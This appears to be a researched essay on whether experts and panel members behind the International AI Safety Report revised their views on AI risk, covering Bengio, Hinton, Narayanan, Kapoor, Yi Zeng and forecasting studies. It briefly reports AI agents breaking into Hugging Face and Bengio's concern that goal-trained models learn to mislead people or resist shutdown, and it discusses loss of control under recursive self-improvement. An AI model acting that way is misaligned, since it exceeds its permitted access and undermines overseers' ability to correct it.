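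By the definition used for the Report's contributors, Bengio changed his beliefs about timing, how capable AI would become and whether anyone could control it. He also questioned for the first time whether his research matched his values. His change of mind was therefore unusually thorough by the time the British government appointed him Chair. The post's acknowledgements include Sören Mindermann, later the Report's scientific lead, so some future contributors exchanged views before the project began.

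### Hinton's estimates

Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he, Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, had all revised their estimates of when AI would reach human levels of broad ability (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). Hinton had told the New York Times in May that he used to think this was 30 to 50 years away or more and no longer did. He left his job at Google that spring so that he could speak openly about AI's risks.

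LeCun, who has not contributed to the Report, does not think today's AI systems pose catastrophic risks, according to Goldman (2026) in the Fortune interview *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*. All three men brought forward their dates for advanced AI, but only two became alarmed. An earlier date makes the question of how dangerous advanced AI will be more pressing, but a person's answer also depends on whether they think people will be able to control it.

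Hinton was a senior adviser for the 2025 Report. In December 2024, about three weeks after its writers finished, a BBC Radio 4 presenter asked him whether he had changed his analysis that AI had a one in ten chance of wiping out humanity. Hinton replied "Not really, 10 to 20", and said that AI was developing much faster than he had expected.

His estimate appears to have risen from 10% to 10–20%, perhaps by half if one takes the middle of the new range, but by his own description it hardly moved. People who give such numbers aloud are probably reporting a rough level of worry, so the shift is weak evidence of a change in belief.

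Hinton still gave 10 to 20% in August 2025. He also guessed that AI would match human abilities in five to 20 years, the same range he had given in May 2023. His expected date had therefore moved back by about two years, though he had originally offered the range "without much confidence". Both estimates barely changed while he advised on the Report.

### The Chair's note on o3

Bengio's note at the front of the 2025 Report is the only place in the series where a contributor describes something they had expected wrongly. OpenAI's early results for o3 were significantly better than any previous model's on some of the field's hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science.

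Bengio was surprised by a result on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. The puzzles are easy for most people and had long been hard for AI. Bengio admitted that he and many other experts had thought this breakthrough was out of reach "until recently".

Those last two words leave the timing unclear. Bengio may have revised his expectation when he saw o3's results, or a few months earlier, when OpenAI released o1. He also didn't name the other experts, so the note doesn't show how many contributors shared the mistake.

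Elsewhere in the note, Bengio wrote that o3 was evidence that the pace of advances "may remain high or even accelerate". Eight months earlier, in a blog post about the Interim Report, he had written that current trends could plateau at any moment or could accelerate. The post summarised the group's findings, so it is an imperfect record of his own expectations, but in January 2025 he clearly emphasised continued speed.

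The note is much more cautious about danger. Bengio reminded readers that AI had gained capabilities since the contributors assessed the risks. He listed risks that o3 might affect, including cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control, and said that the same abilities might help with protection. There was no public information about how o3 performed on open-ended tasks, or any that could confirm or rule out major new risks. He did not say that he had raised his estimate of any of the risks he listed.

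ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also surprised Bengio with their deliberate reasoning two years earlier. Both times, he had expected such reasoning to be harder for AI than it was, and he came to expect faster progress. He recorded the second change of mind in the Report, but the Report didn't cause it, since the results arrived after the writing had ended and he would have seen them anyway.

### More hope and no less alarm

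In October 2025, Fortune reported Bengio's prediction that major risks from AI models could appear in five to ten years, possibly sooner. He also argued that even a 1% chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction or the destruction of democracy would be unacceptable. This is closer to a core belief than an estimate. Someone who holds it will want strong precautions whether they think the chance is 2% or 50%, so Bengio's estimate could change a lot without changing his public message.

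Three months later, according to Goldman, he said that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Three years earlier he had felt "desperate" because he had no idea how anyone could fix the problem. By January 2026 he was very confident that it was possible to build AI systems without hidden goals.

The reason he gave was research at LawZero, a non-profit he had founded in June 2025 to work on what he calls Scientist AI. Companies train their leading models to achieve outcomes, such as completing a task or pleasing a user. Bengio thinks this can teach a model to mislead people or resist being switched off. A Scientist AI would learn only to make honest predictions about the world, with transparent reasoning about probabilities, and would have no goals of its own. It could speed up scientific work and serve as an independent check on AI agents that do have goals.

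Bengio acknowledged that few researchers who focus on catastrophic risk share his confidence. In an interview with Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in April 2026, he went further and argued that the same honest predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the method would be that reliable in practice. They also point out that the most capable systems are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

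Bengio also has an interest in the answer. His interview with Goldman appeared on the day LawZero announced its board and advisory council, and in September 2026 the Canadian and German governments awarded LawZero CAN$300 million. Someone who raises money for a solution has good reason to sound confident in it, and the self-serving bias that Bengio described in 2023 could just as easily affect an advocate of AI safety. But he had been working on the idea since before the Interim Report appeared, which suggests that his confidence came from the research rather than the fundraising.

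By the autumn he sounded as alarmed in public as ever. In RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), published in September, he said that humanity was "losing control" of AI and compared governing it to nuclear arms control. OpenAI had disclosed that a group of its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July. Bengio called autonomous action of this kind the central threat. He described the destruction of humanity as one extreme possibility, but still expressed optimism that people could steer the technology towards democratic values. In November, he gave the warning quoted in the headline of CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

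These statements are compatible with what Bengio said in January. He became more confident that a safe design exists, but he doesn't appear to have become more confident that companies will adopt one in time. He told Goldman that a technical solution would not be enough without good governance.

He also did not present the events of 2026 as a surprise. "People like me have been expecting this for a long time," he told AFP. By his own account, he had expected it since early 2023, and before that he thought such systems were decades away. If the break-in matched what he already expected, it would have given him little reason to revise his beliefs.

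Bengio has come closest to crediting the Report with changing his mind in the foreword to the 2026 edition, where he wrote that working with its contributors had left him hopeful. He was describing his colleagues' ability to cooperate, and people tend to be generous in forewords.

### *AI as Normal Technology*

Narayanan and Kapoor have spent the same period arguing against the expectation that AI will soon transform everything at once. They set out their general view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, three months after the 2025 Report, which included Kapoor's section on open models.

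They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades. Their argument depends on distinguishing three processes: researchers invent better AI methods, companies turn those methods into products, and people and organisations learn to use the products. The first can happen very quickly, but the other two can't, because firms have to reorganise work and satisfy regulators, and mistakes can be expensive.

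Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. Productivity barely improved for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because owners had to redesign whole factories around production lines. For AI, they cited an August 2024 study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that most used it so little that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

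The essay describes extreme risk as a chain in which greater capability gives AI systems greater power, which leads to loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They argue that people who fear superintelligence assume highly capable systems will inevitably gain power, and so concentrate on giving them good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead prevent the systems from gaining that much power, through auditing, monitoring, limited access rights and automatic cut-offs. They expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work.

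The essay is a good baseline for measuring later changes in belief because it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. It predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. It gives no probabilities and presents its view as the median outcome.

Narayanan and Kapoor gave little space to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do better research. They wrote that RSI might be possible and might speed up progress in AI methods without limit, but that a gradual increase in automation was more likely than a sudden takeoff. They also thought the speed of this progress was not directly relevant to AI's impacts, because benefits and risks came mainly from the use of AI and only secondarily from its development.

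The position is consistent with what Narayanan wrote about the extinction statement in 2023, when he and his co-authors said the main danger was the people who control technology. He still held that view after two years of rapid progress and two editions of the Report.

### The exchange with the *AI 2027* authors

The same month, another group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and superintelligence follows within a few years. The two texts quickly became the standard statements of opposite views.

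In July 2025, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, attended a two-day workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. The participants looked for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find almost none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist and another participant, then drafted a joint statement. The others rewrote it until each was satisfied that it represented their views, and they published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

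Narayanan and Kapoor made several commitments there that went beyond their essay:

- They agreed that AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, though they did not think that this would make the underlying jobs easy to automate.
- They agreed that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it within the next decade. In that case, their framework would have failed.
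- They agreed that rapid improvements in AI made in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic.

In a footnote, they repeated their earlier admission that "our whole thesis might be wrong", and that this was more likely if someone achieved recursive self-improvement. They still expected bottlenecks such as the lack of real-world data to prevent a runaway process. They also expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

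Naming the evidence that would refute a view is a commitment that few contributors have made in public. It doesn't mean that the view has changed. The only people in the exchange who reported a revised number were the *AI 2027* authors, who do not contribute to the Report:

| *AI 2027* author | Median date for strong AGI, April 2025 | Median date, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
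| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

They attributed the later dates to events since April and to improvements in their forecasting model, and did not cite the conversations with Narayanan and Kapoor as a reason.

Some of the joint predictions now look wrong. Both sides expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. But by December 2026, an internal Anthropic model had found the proof that settled the invariant subspace problem. The prediction made no exception for mathematics, though mathematics is arguably a special case because other mathematicians and software can check a proof.

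For the workshop's joint statement, Kapoor and his opponents had to say under their own names what they expected and by when. The Report's writers only had to agree on a description of the literature, and could attribute each view to "some experts". The workshop process exposes a person's beliefs to challenge much more directly. Kapoor was also writing for the 2026 Report in the same months, so the effects of the two on him can't be fully separated, but the joint statement credits only the workshop and other conversations.

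Two months before the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor had also corrected how they presented their view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they renamed their newsletter, previously called AI Snake Oil, explaining that they were moving from AI's present effects to its medium-term future. The new name therefore reflects a change of subject, not a conversion from scepticism. They also wrote that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, and that they should have made it clearer that resilience, society's ability to adapt to harm and recover from it, matters for diffuse harms as well as for catastrophes.

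### What moved in 2026

Software engineering was Narayanan and Kapoor's best test case in 2026, because AI had advanced further there than in almost any other profession. In June, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argued in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that there was enough evidence to reject the idea that mass layoffs follow once AI reaches a certain level of capability. They compared knowledge work to a sandwich, in which the middle layer is carrying out a task and the outer layers are deciding what to do and delivering the result. AI compresses the middle layer, but people still have to do the outer two, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect better capabilities alone to automate.

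They became more confident in a view they already held, but a critic could read the same evidence differently. In April 2025, their essay described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest. By September 2026, Narayanan wrote that AI was producing close to 100% of the code at many companies and teams. Adoption took a year or two in this field, which has few regulatory barriers, whereas the essay had expected change over decades. He answers that outcomes have changed much less than activity, because teams release software moderately faster but the improvement for users remains unclear.

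Narayanan's statements on self-improvement changed more. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a keynote for a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July, he said that the normal-technology framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurred, for example through recursive self-improvement (RSI). He told the audience to take RSI seriously but said that he was not losing sleep over it. He also rejected the label of AI sceptic and compared the scale of AI to that of the industrial revolution. He ended with a vision of "co-superintelligence" between people and AI. He had not used that word before when writing about his own position, but it fits the 2025 essay's claim that AI could not be meaningfully more intelligent than people working with AI's help.

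In September Narayanan responded to a post from Anthropic on measuring the pace of AI development. The company estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Narayanan denied that this put anyone close to an intelligence explosion. He argued that, if software was a guide, people would still have to do the work between individual research tasks even if the tasks themselves were fully automated, and that this work is essential and hard to specify. He also warned that companies could produce more research while making less real progress, because everyone would use similar models and their ideas would become more alike.

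He did see a danger in "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), a closed loop in which AI improves itself with no human bottleneck. He wrote that people can keep control of increasingly capable AI as long as they have enough points of contact with the process, but that they could lose control under full RSI. He called regulating this loop more important and more practical than limiting the computing power used to train a model.

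The reason behind this preference about regulation is a belief about AI risk. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that risks came primarily from the use of AI, and that the speed of development was not directly relevant. By September 2026 Narayanan thought that one way of developing AI could itself cause people to lose control. He doesn't describe this as a change of mind, and the joint statement of November 2025 had already gone partway toward the later view, but this is the clearest shift in his published position.

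### *The missing quadrant*

In November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor joined Rishi Bommasani, who has written for all three editions, to announce a non-profit research organisation called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort views on AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. They think many AI company leaders, and some of those leaders' fiercest critics, take only the potential seriously, while defenders of existing institutions often take only the bottlenecks seriously. They want to take both seriously.

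Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. One side predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and the other replies that clinical trials take years no matter how quickly AI discovers drugs. They agree that trials are the bottleneck, but think the useful question is how to make testing faster without making it unsafe.

The first item on STABL's research agenda is how to measure progress towards RSI. The three say they take RSI seriously because their model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts, and they want to test claims about it. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their first evaluation, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by AI agents.

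Comparing this with the essay of April 2025 shows how much held:

| Question | April 2025 | Statements in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What limits the speed of AI's effects? | The time people and organisations need to adapt, usually decades | Human and organisational change, more than capability |
| Will capabilities keep improving? | Yes, probably indefinitely | Yes, and quickly |
| How important is AI that automates AI research? | Possible, but gradual automation is more likely, and the speed of methods is not directly relevant to impacts | The first item on the research agenda, with closed-loop RSI as a target for regulation |
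| Would it produce superintelligence? | The concept is incoherent as people usually understand it | Not necessarily, because the bottlenecks are outside the laboratory |
| What is the best defence against catastrophe? | Resilience | Resilience, alongside other measures including alignment |

Only the third answer has changed substantially. In Sabatier's terms, it is a secondary belief, and the core belief that institutions decide what a technology does to society has not changed. The shift may also partly reflect that leading companies now say openly that they want to automate their own research, so anyone who studies AI's future has to discuss RSI, however likely they think it is. None of the three has published a probability for RSI, so it is unclear whether they consider it more likely than they did in 2025 or only more worth watching.

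Bommasani's case is the hardest to judge. His signature shows what he thought in November 2026, but he did not write *AI as Normal Technology*, so it can't be used as evidence of his earlier views. He may have reached this position gradually, or he may have held it throughout his work on all three editions.

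## Did the nationally nominated panel change its assessments?

Public statements by members of the Expert Advisory Panel show little change in how they assess AI risk. Yi Zeng, China's member, has the fullest record of such statements. In April 2026 he described the danger in almost the same terms as in July 2023, before he joined the panel. Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland also kept his main view while he served.

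The most conspicuous change to the panel was the absence of the United States from the 2026 list. The US government appears to have given no public reason. Its other decisions at the time suggest that its policy on international cooperation had changed more than its view of the risks.

### Who the nominees speak for

The UK government's July 2025 list of panel members for the International AI Safety Report had 31 names and two vacant seats. At least 18 of the 31 worked for a ministry, a public agency or an international organisation. For example, Denise Wong worked for Singapore's media and technology regulator, and Christian Busch for the Swiss economics ministry. Most of the others were academics or led research institutes, including Antonio Krüger, who heads the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Two worked for companies.

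Nominating a panel member does not commit a government to the report's text, but some descriptions of the panel could easily suggest that nominees speak for their countries. In the UK government's February 2024 announcement of the panel, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, Bengio said that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the panel members "representatives".

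A member's remarks may be a personal opinion, a summary of national experts' views or official policy. Seoighe often summarized the views of Ireland's AI experts, so if Ireland's comments had changed between drafts, it could have been because different experts had replied to him.

### Seoighe and Fox

Seoighe commented publicly on the Report three times within a year. In spring 2024 he told Business Post that it would help governments avoid a late "scramble" to regulate AI. In May he published two notes in the Interim Report, one of which objected to its negative tone. In January 2025 he told Silicon Republic that there was still time to set rules without stifling innovation. He compared AI to aviation in the Wright brothers' day, crediting the analogy to Stuart Russell.

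All three comments rest on the belief that governments can control the risks if they start early. The objection to tone follows from that belief, because policymakers who think the outlook is hopeless have little reason to act.

Seoighe was much less sure about the pace of progress. He told Silicon Republic that AI had "gone exponential" in the previous year or two, but he did not expect that to last. He said that at the current rate, AI would use more power within a few years than the planet could generate. His printed notes had not discussed the pace of progress, so this remark is more useful as a baseline for later comparison than as evidence of a change. By February 2026 he was no longer on the panel.

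Less is on record about the views of Bronwyn Fox, Australia's first member. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, reported that the chief scientist of CSIRO, the national science agency, had called the Interim Report "brave and insightful". The firm did not name the chief scientist, but Fox was at CSIRO and represented Australia on the panel at the time, so the words are presumably hers. A panel member's praise for the Report does not show how dangerous that member thought AI was.

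In the same article, Gilbert + Tobin described the dispute over whether AI progress would slow down as a disagreement between panel members. Bengio and the other contributors had not said who held either view, and the panel's own opinions on the question have never been published.

### Yi Zeng before and after

Zeng leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. In July 2023, two months after signing the extinction statement, he briefed the UN Security Council and published the text as *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023). The UN's meeting summary confirms the text's main points.

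He spoke at length again in 2026, after serving on the panel for all three editions. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), published ten days after the 2026 Report, contains excerpts from an interview with him. On 30 April he joined a Capitol Hill discussion organised by Senator Bernie Sanders, speaking by video link. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* includes a transcript.

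| Question | July 2023 | February and April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does current AI understand anything? | No, it processes information and only seems intelligent | No, it is powerful but does not know what people mean by love |
| Could AI cause a catastrophe without becoming superintelligent? | Yes, because people have no protection against its use of human weaknesses | Yes, because people misunderstand it and cannot tell when or how it will hurt them |
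| Why is superintelligence dangerous? | Nobody has given it a practical reason to protect humankind, and doing so may take decades | Nobody has evidence, or a practical method, for keeping it safe |
| Who should decide on using nuclear weapons? | Always humans | Always humans |
| What should governments do? | Set up a Security Council working group and a UN framework | Slow down, hold off on superintelligence and build an effective international institution |

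Zeng's beliefs about the risk hardly changed. On Capitol Hill he said he had warned the Security Council about AI and nuclear weapons three years earlier, and the 2023 text contains that warning. This is stronger evidence than a contributor's own claim to have been consistent, because the two sets of statements can be compared directly.

The last row of the table shows the largest change, but it concerns policy. In 2023 Zeng did not ask the Security Council to slow down AI development. By 2026 he had joined a public call to stop work on superintelligence. Someone who already thought extinction possible could come to support a pause simply because companies had begun to say that superintelligence was their goal.

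A few of his arguments in 2026 were new. He said that when language models first appeared, people still decided whether and how to use the models' output, but that AI had since become so fast that people might not notice a risk in time. He seems to have formed this belief about how people use AI from developments since 2023.

He also cited work by his institute, which had sorted AI threats into 94 classes and found a counterpart to each in human society. He concluded that AI learns its harmful behaviour from human data, and predicted that it could eventually reproduce every kind of harm that people do. The finding gives a reason for his older worry that AI exploits human weaknesses.

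Zeng also made a new argument based on mathematics. In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped to put all of mathematics on a foundation that was complete, consistent and decidable, so that a mechanical procedure could settle any mathematical question. Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that this was impossible. Zeng inferred that it may also be impossible to prove mathematically that an AI is perfectly safe, and that people should make AI as safe as they can before building anything more powerful.

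The inference is weaker than it sounds, because the theorems rule out only a general method that works in every case. Engineers can still prove that a particular program has a particular property, though defining "safe" precisely enough to prove it is harder. Zeng and Bengio both signed the extinction statement, but Zeng's doubt about a technical solution contrasts with Bengio's growing confidence since 2025 that researchers can build AI without hidden goals.

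Zeng told Sanders that a future superintelligence could be "super altruistic", and that its attitude to humans might depend on whether humans learned to treat other species better. When Sanders asked whether Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% was exaggerated, Zeng sided with Hinton but gave no figure of his own.

These views are hard to separate entirely from official ones. Zeng's 2023 text also ran in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, and his 2026 interviewer was a commentator for the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. In the interview he recommended China's Global AI Governance Initiative to other countries. But his warnings go further than China's policy of trying to balance innovation and safety, as Xue Lan of Tsinghua University described it at the same Capitol Hill event.

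*US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), an account of the event from Xue's Institute for AI International Governance, reports that the four speakers warned current assessments may underestimate the risk of uncontrollable AI. Zeng, one of the four, had advised on the 2026 Report only months earlier. However, the account summarises the four speakers' views together and doesn't name any assessment, so it can't establish that he thought the Report underestimated this risk.

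### Oliver and Gill

Nuria Oliver, Spain's member since 2024, said in an interview in the month of her appointment that AI would not be the solution to the challenges of the 21st century but would certainly be part of it (Barcelona City Council, *Nuria Oliver*, 2024). She directs ELLIS Alicante, a non-profit research foundation that at the time described its work as covering algorithmic fairness, privacy, inclusive technology and the social impact of AI.

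Oliver was still on the panel when the 2026 Report dropped its sections on bias and privacy. She may have agreed with the narrower scope, or disliked it and stayed to advise on the rest. Her 2024 remarks were mostly about which uses and harms of AI deserve attention, so they would be hard to compare with a later statement about loss of control.

Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy on technology, has also served on the panel for every edition. When the UN (2026) announced the first report of its own scientific panel in July 2026, Gill stressed that where institutions, skills and data are lacking, AI can displace workers, widen inequality and leave communities dependent on systems designed without them in mind. In the same announcement, Bengio said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increased.

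The two men had worked on the same three editions but stressed very different dangers. Gill spoke about the unequal spread of AI's benefits, a subject close to the section on the global divide in AI research that Bengio and colleagues had just cut from the 2026 Report. But he was speaking as a UN official at a UN launch, and a few quoted sentences can't show how likely he considers other risks.

### Replaced nominees

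Nine of the 33 seats changed hands or fell vacant between May 2024 and February 2026.

| Seat | May 2024 | January 2025 | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Bronwyn Fox | Bronwyn Fox | vacant | Liming Zhu |
| France | Guillaume Avrin | Guillaume Avrin | Guillaume Avrin | new member |
| Ireland | Ciarán Seoighe | Ciarán Seoighe | Ciarán Seoighe | new member |
| Kenya | Mary Kerema (interim) | Nusu Mwamanzi | Mary Kerema | Mary Kerema |
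| OECD | no seat | Jerry Sheehan | Audrey Plonk | Audrey Plonk |
| Philippines | Dominic Ligot | Dominic Ligot | vacant | new member |
| United Arab Emirates | Marwan Alserkal | Marwan Alserkal | Noora AlMalek | Noora AlMalek |
| United Kingdom | Angela McLean | Chris Johnson | Chris Johnson | Chris Johnson |
| United States | Saif Khan | Saif Khan | Abby Warren | no member |

Bengio and colleagues' author list for the 2026 Report doesn't match names to countries. Its other new names are Leandro Angelo Aguirre, Jonathan Collas and Aoife McLysaght, who presumably took the Philippine, French and Irish seats. Australia's choice is certain, because the Australian government's page on the report names Zhu, a research director at Data61, the digital research arm of CSIRO.

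Most of these changes look like ordinary turnover. McLean was the British government's chief scientific adviser, and Johnson is chief scientific adviser to the science and technology department, which publishes the Report. Plonk is deputy director of the OECD directorate that Sheehan led. Fox had left CSIRO for the University of New South Wales by January 2025, months before Australia's seat became vacant. Nothing public suggests that a government removed anyone for their opinions on AI risk.

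Replacements still make it harder to track assessments over time. If Ireland's comments on the 2026 draft were calmer or more worried than Seoighe's earlier ones, McLysaght might simply see the evidence differently. The other 24 members served on all three editions, including Balaraman Ravindran of India, Hiroaki Kitano of Japan, Haroon Sheikh of the Netherlands and Andrea Monti of Italy. Researchers could ask these members how their views changed.

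### The absence of the United States

The United States kept its seat on the panel for at least several months after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The 2025 Report lists Khan, who had advised the commerce secretary on emerging technologies under Joe Biden, as the American member. By July 2025, Warren, the Department of Commerce's deputy general counsel for AI and technology, had succeeded him.

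When the 2026 Report came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to sign it, though he said the country had given feedback on earlier versions. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment.

Bengio probably used "sign" to mean that the US government did not want to be listed as a nominating country or have its nominee named, since the published procedures include no step at which governments sign anything. A nominee who disputed particular findings could have stayed and asked for a printed objection, if that option still applied in 2026. A government that withdraws altogether may care more about being associated with the report than about any one finding.

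One possible explanation is that the administration disliked the content. One piece of evidence for this is that American officials commented on drafts, which would be odd if they had already decided to leave. But nobody has identified a passage that the United States opposed.

The other explanation is a general retreat from international bodies, and there is more evidence for it. The United States opposed all multilateral initiatives on AI governance at a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Axios (2025) reported that no American officials spoke at AI Safety Connect, held during the same UN gathering, although policymakers from Finland, Singapore and India did. In January 2026, the month before the Report appeared, the United States also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization.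 An administration with that policy could have declined to back the Report whatever its findings were.

The policy explanation is therefore more likely. Even if American officials rejected some findings, that would not show that anyone had changed their mind, because one administration nominated Khan in 2024 and another declined to back the 2026 Report.

Other governments also turned away from talk of safety without leaving the panel. According to Lawfare, the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, scaled back its concern with AI safety in favour of messages about prosperity. The other six members all had nominees in 2026. The British ministers' forewords show a similar shift. In May 2024 Michelle Donelan described AI safety as one of humanity's greatest challenges. In the 2026 Report, Kanishka Narayan presented a shared understanding of AI as a way to build trust and enable adoption.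 Yet the 2026 Report gave more cause for concern about biological weapons and cyberattacks than the report Donelan introduced.

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who wrote the other foreword in 2026, tied AI safety in India and the Global South to inclusion and the readiness of institutions. He also listed concentration of power among the challenges that the Report reviews, although Bengio and colleagues had dropped its section on market concentration. Ravindran, the Indian panel member, may not share the minister's priorities.

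### American policy since the 2026 Report

The United States continued to reject global governance of AI during 2026, but by the autumn it had softened its attitude to safety testing. In June a senior State Department official, Jacob Helberg, said that governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States took part only at working level in the UN's dialogue on AI governance that summer, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

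On 25 September, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Four days later, Trump published an accord in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia voluntarily committed to safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

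In October the administration dropped its request that American developers not share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. Officials who thought the risks imaginary would have had little reason to allow such tests, so some officials probably took the dangers seriously by then. But the reversal came about eight months after the United States declined to back the 2026 Report, so it is a poor guide to what officials believed in February.

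## How far do experts move when their beliefs about AI risk are measured?

Experts' estimates of AI risk have moved little over the weeks or months that researchers have tracked them. In the most intensive study, 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk spent two months arguing. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptical group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Experts have had more reason to revise their expectations of what AI can do, because AI has repeatedly progressed faster than they expected. No study has followed the Report's contributors as a group, though three of them co-authored papers on this research.

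### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people: 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, and 80 superforecasters. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the superforecasters had a record of accurate forecasts over short periods. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that helped others forecast better.

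The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues wrote in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that neither group had persuaded the other much, although both had an incentive to try.

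The two groups were often closer on short-term questions. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI models reached that standard in 2025, earlier than either group expected.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Institute found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI. According to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they had given these probabilities to the results that AI models went on to achieve:

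| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The superforecasters, who were less worried, were therefore also more surprised by AI progress. This is a weak reason for them to reconsider their low estimates of extinction risk. Someone can wrongly doubt that a model will pass a mathematics test without being wrong about whether AI could kill everyone, and the superforecasters did as well as the experts over the full set of questions.

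Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, which Yoshua Bengio credits with changing his mind. The tournament therefore tested how much argument could change forecasters' beliefs without dramatic news.

### Eight weeks on one question

Some readers thought the tournament covered too many topics to change anyone's mind. The writer Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

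Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the team expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of them. Rose Hadshar, a co-author of the paper, later joined the writing group for the 2026 Report.

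The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on AI risk. Everyone then debated on an online forum and, every two weeks, had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise the other person's view. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with risk specialists. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

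The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that left the world economy or population very small for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
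| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median estimate rose while their mean fell, so the direction of their movement depends on which average one uses. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered theirs, and one corrected a typing error. The concerned group moved more consistently, with six members lowering their estimates and none raising theirs.

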